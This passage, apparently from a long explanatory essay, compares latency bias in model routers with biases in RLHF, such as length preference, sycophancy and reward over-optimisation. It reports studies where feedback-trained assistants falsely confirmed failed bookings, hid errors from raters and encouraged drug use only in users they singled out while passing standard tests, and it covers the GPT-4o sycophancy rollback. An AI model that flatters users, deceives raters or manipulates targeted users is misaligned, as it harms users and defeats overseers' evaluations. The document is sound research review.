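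Sridhar and colleagues scored the routers on accuracy minus a penalty for cost. The safer version beat the best competing online router by an average of about 7.0% on one benchmark, 2.3% on another and 0.8% on a third. The theory assumes that the predictor's error for each model is a fixed amount plus random noise, but the researchers found that the error also depended on the request.

The bigger problem for a router with latency bias is that the method treats the chosen model's reward as the truth. Suppose the predictor has learned from checked answers that S's quality is 0.80, but the rewards are user ratings that average 0.53. The router would estimate that the predictor overrates S by 0.27 and subtract that amount, replacing an accurate estimate with a biased one. An operator could use surrogates safely only if the rewards came from checked answers or corrected ratings.

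### Weighting by the chance of being seen

Search engines dealt with a related bias by using selection probabilities. People click the top result more often partly because many never look further down, an effect known as position bias. Suppose all 100 searchers look at the first result and 20 look at the fifth. If 40 click the first and 10 click the fifth, the first gets four times as many clicks, but the fifth is clicked by half of the people who see it, compared with 40% for the first. Dividing each result's clicks by the chance that a searcher sees it corrects for this. A search engine can estimate that chance by swapping results at random and comparing how often people click the same page in different positions.

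Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The earlier correction for busy and quiet days is another case of it.

The same method can correct for differences in who leaves a rating. Suppose half of S's users are on phones, where 2% rate answers and 43% of those ratings are thumbs-up. The other half use computers, where 8% rate answers and 63% of those ratings are thumbs-up. The plain average is 0.59 because most ratings come from computers. Counting each phone rating 50 times and each computer rating 12.5 times gives 0.53, which is what the average would be if everyone rated, provided the users who rate on each device are typical of all users on that device.

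But 0.53 is still 0.27 below S's quality. Weighting corrects for missing ratings, and here the missing ratings would also have been distorted, because the users who hadn't clicked waited 20 seconds too. Search engines face the same limit if people click the top result because they trust the ranking. Those clicks are misleading even though everyone saw the result.

Weighting is also difficult when users' silence depends on the answer itself. In the earlier example of selective silence, every rating was accurate, so checking only rated answers would give a correction of zero and leave S's average at 0.57. Weighting would recover the true value of 0.80 if the operator knew how often users rate useful and useless answers, but the logs don't show which silent users got a useful answer.

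The operator therefore also has to check some unrated answers. The ratings then help much less, because they cover fewer than 3% of S's answers. Even the best use of them would reduce the number of checks needed by only about 5%. The correction would be more useful if the operator asked a random sample of users for a rating and most of them replied.

### How to notice a correction that has failed

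A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for every type of request. In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, S takes longer over the hard ones, so users mark those answers down more:

| S's requests | Wait | Thumbs-up rate | After adding 0.27 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 s | 0.78 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 30 s | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Suppose F's quality is 0.63 on easy requests and 0.57 on hard ones. The router would send the hard requests to F and lose 13 useful answers in every 100. A score above 1 is an obvious warning, but comparing checked quality with the corrected rating for each type is more dependable. Here the corrected ratings are 0.15 too high on easy requests and 0.15 too low on hard ones. With 50 checks of each type, the two errors would differ by about 3.6 standard errors, so the operator would probably notice and could then correct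 each type separately.

Checks drawn from unrepresentative traffic show a different sign of trouble. If easy answers are quicker to grade and make up 80 of the expert's 100 checks, the average correction is only 0.18, which puts S at 0.71 instead of 0.80. The operator can notice this without further checks, because users gave the checked answers an average rating of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for all of S's rated answers. The mix of topics and waiting times would differ too. Counting each hard check four times as much as each easy one restores the correction to 0.27, but the estimate is less precise because it relies heavily on the 20 hard answers. If the expert had checked no hard requests, weighting could not correct the estimate. Zhang and colleagues recommend drawing both kinds of label from real traffic and adding a few expert checks whenever the service expands into a new field.

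A correction also becomes inaccurate when a model's speed changes. Suppose S moves to faster servers and its wait drops from 20 seconds to 8. Its thumbs-up rate rises to 0.71, and the old correction raises that to 0.98, although its answers are no better than before. Suppose instead that its wait grows to 34 seconds, perhaps because the router is now sending it more requests. Its corrected score would then be 0.59, and the router would go back to F.

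When a correction expires, the model's corrected score jumps at the same time as its waiting time changes. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to keep checking a small stream of answers after launch, and these checks would also reveal the problem, but more slowly. After the move to faster servers, 50 new checks would show an average gap of about 0.09 instead of 0.27, a change of roughly three standard errors. Collecting them takes five days at ten checks a day, while the log of waiting times shows the change almost at once. An operator who has measured the penalty per second with randomised delays can adjust the correction immediately and use the new checks to confirm the adjustment.

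## The same fault in training language models on human feedback

A router learns which finished model to use. Companies also use human judgements to train the models themselves, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have studied biased judgements in model training for longer than in routing, and in one case the bias contributed to a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw.

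### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which is a second model that gives any answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people chose. The formula is the one that Chiang and colleagues use for votes in a router. Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that maximise:

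score from the reward model − λ × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the starting model's. A larger λ keeps the two sets of probabilities closer together.

| RLHF | Model router |
|---|---|
| People choose between two answers | Users rate one answer or vote between two |
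| A reward model predicts their choices | The router estimates each model's average rating |
| Training makes high-scoring answers more likely | The router sends more requests to the model with the higher estimate |
| A penalty limits the distance from the starting model | A minimum share of requests goes to every model |

People who compare answers for RLHF usually see both answers finished, so waiting time seldom affects their choices. But any feature that changes their choices without making the answer better, such as length or flattery, can mislead training in the same way that latency misleads the router. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines a bias closer to impatience, which comes from the state raters are in when they judge. A reward model can learn that bias too, and training can then amplify it.

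A reward model spreads a bias further than a router's running average does. If users in the two-model example mark S down for its wait, only S's estimate falls. A reward model that has learned to score long answers higher does so on every prompt, including prompts that nobody has rated.

### Longer answers

The best-documented bias of this kind favors longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences. They sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after RLHF within each group, so that any gain within the groups could not come from longer answers. They also repeated the training with a reward that depended only on length.

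| Source of the preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of the score gain not due to length | Win rate after RLHF | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices on general questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Upvotes on technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Synthetic preferences on conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

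The win rates come from AI judges comparing each model's answers with the starting model's. These judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the win rates. On the general questions, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the limit on drift pushed training towards more descriptive answers, because padding and repetition would have moved the model too far from its starting point. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

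They traced most of the problem to the reward models. On the general questions, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. Balancing the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation, but the model's accuracy then fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It had apparently learned little about human choices on those questions except that people chose longer answers.

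Developers now watch for this. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) checked that their reward model's scores correlated little with response length before they trained Meta's chatbot on users' reactions. Average length then changed by no more than 2%.

In a router, length bias can hide latency bias, because longer answers generally take longer to produce. Suppose S's answers are longer than F's, and their length alone raises S's thumbs-up rate by 0.10, while the wait lowers it by 0.27. S's rating is then 0.63, slightly ahead of F's 0.60. An operator who correctly measured the effect of waiting and added it back would estimate S's quality at 0.90, when it is actually 0.80.

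### Agreement with the user

In this research, sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

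Sharma and colleagues tested whether human choices encourage this, using 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model then predicted the human choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was mild.

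They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not check the facts online.

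Training against this reward model had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so human preferences can't be its only cause.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available models and intermediate versions from five families to find where sycophancy originates. Before any training as assistants, the models largely did not abandon a stated answer when the user objected, but every version tested after such training did. Some of these later versions had only learned to imitate example answers, so the result points to assistant training in general and not specifically to learning from preferences.

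### How a small bias grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns a biased reward into biased behaviour. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. β is the inverse of λ and determines how strongly training favours high-scoring answers.

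Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by e^β. With β at 1, the model agrees 40% of the time, and with β at 3, 83%. If corrections scored one point higher instead, agreement would fall to 8% with β at 1. The starting rate of agreement matters too. If the model initially agreed 0.1% of the time, the same one-point bias toward agreement would raise that to only 2% with β at 3.

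A router is less gradual, since even a lead of 0.01 in the ratings would eventually bring F nearly all the traffic.

Shapira and colleagues measured the bias in publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they generated several answers to one of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of answers. The same procedure reduced sycophancy on the remaining prompts, where the corrections scored higher.

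They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer answers that repeat it. Paid raters often judge answers to other people's prompts, but a thumbs-up in a chat product nearly always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. A router learns from this same kind of rating.

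### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

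OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish how much the ratings contributed.

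OpenAI's tests before the release failed in a way that a router's operator could easily repeat. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and saw good results in their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this, and it released the update because users liked it. As in the two-model example, a trial that compares ratings can't reveal a fault in what the ratings measure.

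OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said that it would also let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure, but users could stay satisfied with wrong advice if they never discover the error.

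### Training for hearts

Han and colleagues describe more precisely how user reactions affect a model. Users of Meta's chatbot add a heart to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on experts' choices. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

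| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score is only a reward model's estimate of quality.

Training made the model say "bye" more often because of an accidental pattern in the data. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not asked to leave. The hearts were also a poor measure of accuracy, since the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

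Han and colleagues nevertheless found the reward model useful for prediction. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that they had not trained for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. A figure like that shows that the model predicts ratings well, but an operator can't take it as proof that the ratings are sound.

### When the feedback rewards harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They had Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training, talk with users simulated by other language models. They then trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and repeated the process.

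In one set of conversations, a simulated user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant was telling users that the booking had succeeded, or questioning whether they should travel. In another set, users described temptations such as drug use and rewarded encouragement, which the assistant learned to give.

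Williams and colleagues then changed the second set so that only 2% of its users rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background details and encouraged them, but gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding conventional safety data improved the model's results on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training data. Training often went better when another AI model first removed harmful conversations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then talked users out of booking more often, which is harder to detect.

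The experiment shows that a small group of such users can be enough, and that an average rating over all users could hide what the model does to that group. It doesn't show how common such users are, because no real users took part and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The booking assistant could lie because users saw its message but not the tool's error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. It assumes that a rater sees some of what the AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever behaviour seems better given that belief. RLHF then rewards behaviour for how good it looks to the rater.

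In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads only a log. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the rater assumes that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, hiding a failure looks better than reporting it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite problem, overjustification, arises when raters are too suspicious. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so a rater who doubts that it happened will prefer an agent that prints long logs, even though they would rather not read them.

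They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, RLHF favours behaviour that isn't the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to the rater. They measure both problems against the best behaviour.

A router's users are in a similar position. They experience the whole wait but don't see what the model did during it. If S spends ten seconds checking a figure that turns out to be right, its answer looks the same as an unchecked one. Users would have a reason to rate S higher only if it showed the checking, and showing it would make the answer longer.

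Lang and colleagues also gave the learning system the rater's exact beliefs. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour every time, while the informed version chose correctly in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, different goals would have led the rater to make exactly the same choices, so no amount of feedback could distinguish between those goals. Separating S's quality from the effect of its wait is the same kind of identification problem.

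### Over-optimisation

If a reward model is partly right, training against it usually improves answers at first. Push further and the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained other reward models to imitate it, optimised language models against the imitations, and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows this curve:

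gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. As d increases, the gold score starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. From the formula, it returns to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. Training that goes that far has lost all the improvement, even though the score the developers can see is still rising.

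Quality rises at first because even a flawed reward model can distinguish a terrible answer from a decent one. The flaws matter more when training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which are often the ones the reward model overrates most. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. How the curve depends on the amount of human data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but did not derive a law for its effect.

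The router in the two-model example has no such early improvement, because every request it moves from S to F lowers average quality.

Repeated rounds of training can make a bias grow further. In online preference learning, the model writes answers, a reward model or the language model itself picks the better ones, and the model is trained on those choices before it writes the next set. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that models trained this way moved further with each round from the mix of features that people originally preferred. If each round multiplied the odds of a favoured feature by 1.5, the share of answers with that feature would rise from 20% to 56% after four rounds.

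Kim and colleagues' remedy estimates which features, such as clarity, tone or harmlessness, decided the original human choices. It then assigns features to new prompts in the same proportions and tells the model to write accordingly. On a standard test that adjusts for length, it improved on the starting model by 2.11 percentage points more than an ordinary online method did. It also reduced length bias, although it wasn't designed to. But because it keeps the original proportions, it would preserve any excessive preference for flattery among the first raters.

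### What the remedies can do

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward resembles correcting a router's ratings for waiting time, but it works less well. In two of Singhal and colleagues' three settings, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward. In the third, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94 and won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and might have made it worse. A penalty on one feature doesn't correct the other errors in the reward, so the model can still learn to exploit them.

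Shapira and colleagues instead propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example above, the penalty would be one point. They prove that this penalty changes the result of training as little as possible, but they haven't tried it in training. It also requires software that can detect agreement reliably, and developers have to know which of the users' beliefs are false.

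Arena corrects for style after votes are collected, using a method it calls style control. The method adds terms for differences in length and formatting, such as headings and lists, to the statistical model that ranks AI models from votes. Each AI model's rank then reflects how it would do against an answer of similar style. Chi and colleagues did much the same for length and latency in Copilot Arena. The method works to the extent that style varies independently of quality. If a model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some of its real merit, much as an operator who compares S's quick and slow answers can confuse the effect of difficulty with that of waiting. Style control also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the raw votes is still using biased data.

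Limiting the drift from the starting model reduces both good and bad changes. When Singhal and colleagues tripled λ in one test, the average length of answers to the general questions after training fell from 230 tokens to 120, and the share of the score gain not due to length rose from 2% to 15%. But the answers won only 45% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on drift produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance, and that its effect was mainly the same as stopping training earlier. Similarly, an operator who kept half the router's traffic on S would limit the loss of quality, but the router would still rank the models wrongly.

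Expert checks address the error itself, and Xia and colleagues' corrections for biased preferences also use them in training. The checks are harder to keep up to date in training than in a router. A hundred graded answers from S remain good evidence about S until its maker changes it. Each round of training, however, changes the answers, and may favour the kinds that the experts haven't seen. Persuasive falsehoods can also fool the experts, as they sometimes fooled Sharma and colleagues' raters.

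### Where the comparison breaks down

A router can only choose among existing models, so its loss can't exceed the quality gap between them. It can't make F flatter users or falsely confirm a booking. Training has no such limit, because it changes what the model writes. The repeated farewells and false booking confirmations became common only because training rewarded them.

The difference narrows as the number of options grows. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose. The gap came from selection alone, since no training took place. A router with five models has far fewer chances to find an answer that exploits the rater. But if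 one of the five flatters users and the router takes account of who is asking, the router could learn to send that model the users who reward flattery.

A router's mistake is also easier to undo. The operator changes a setting, and S, which is unchanged, gets its traffic back. A developer can reverse training too if it has kept the earlier version, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. But going back also discards whatever the update had improved. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, and it could not simply remove the effect of the thumbs data from the finished model.

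Latency is unusually easy to study because the software records it to the millisecond and an operator can delay an answer at random without changing its words. Length is just as easy to record, but nobody can lengthen an answer without changing what it says. Persuasiveness and flattery are even harder to study. Researchers can randomise whether a user mentions a false belief, but this measures how the AI model responds, not how much raters reward it for agreeing. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that none of this research tests whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

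People also know when they have waited, so many of them can probably say whether an answer was useful regardless of how long it took. But a user persuaded by a false answer will say it was useful.
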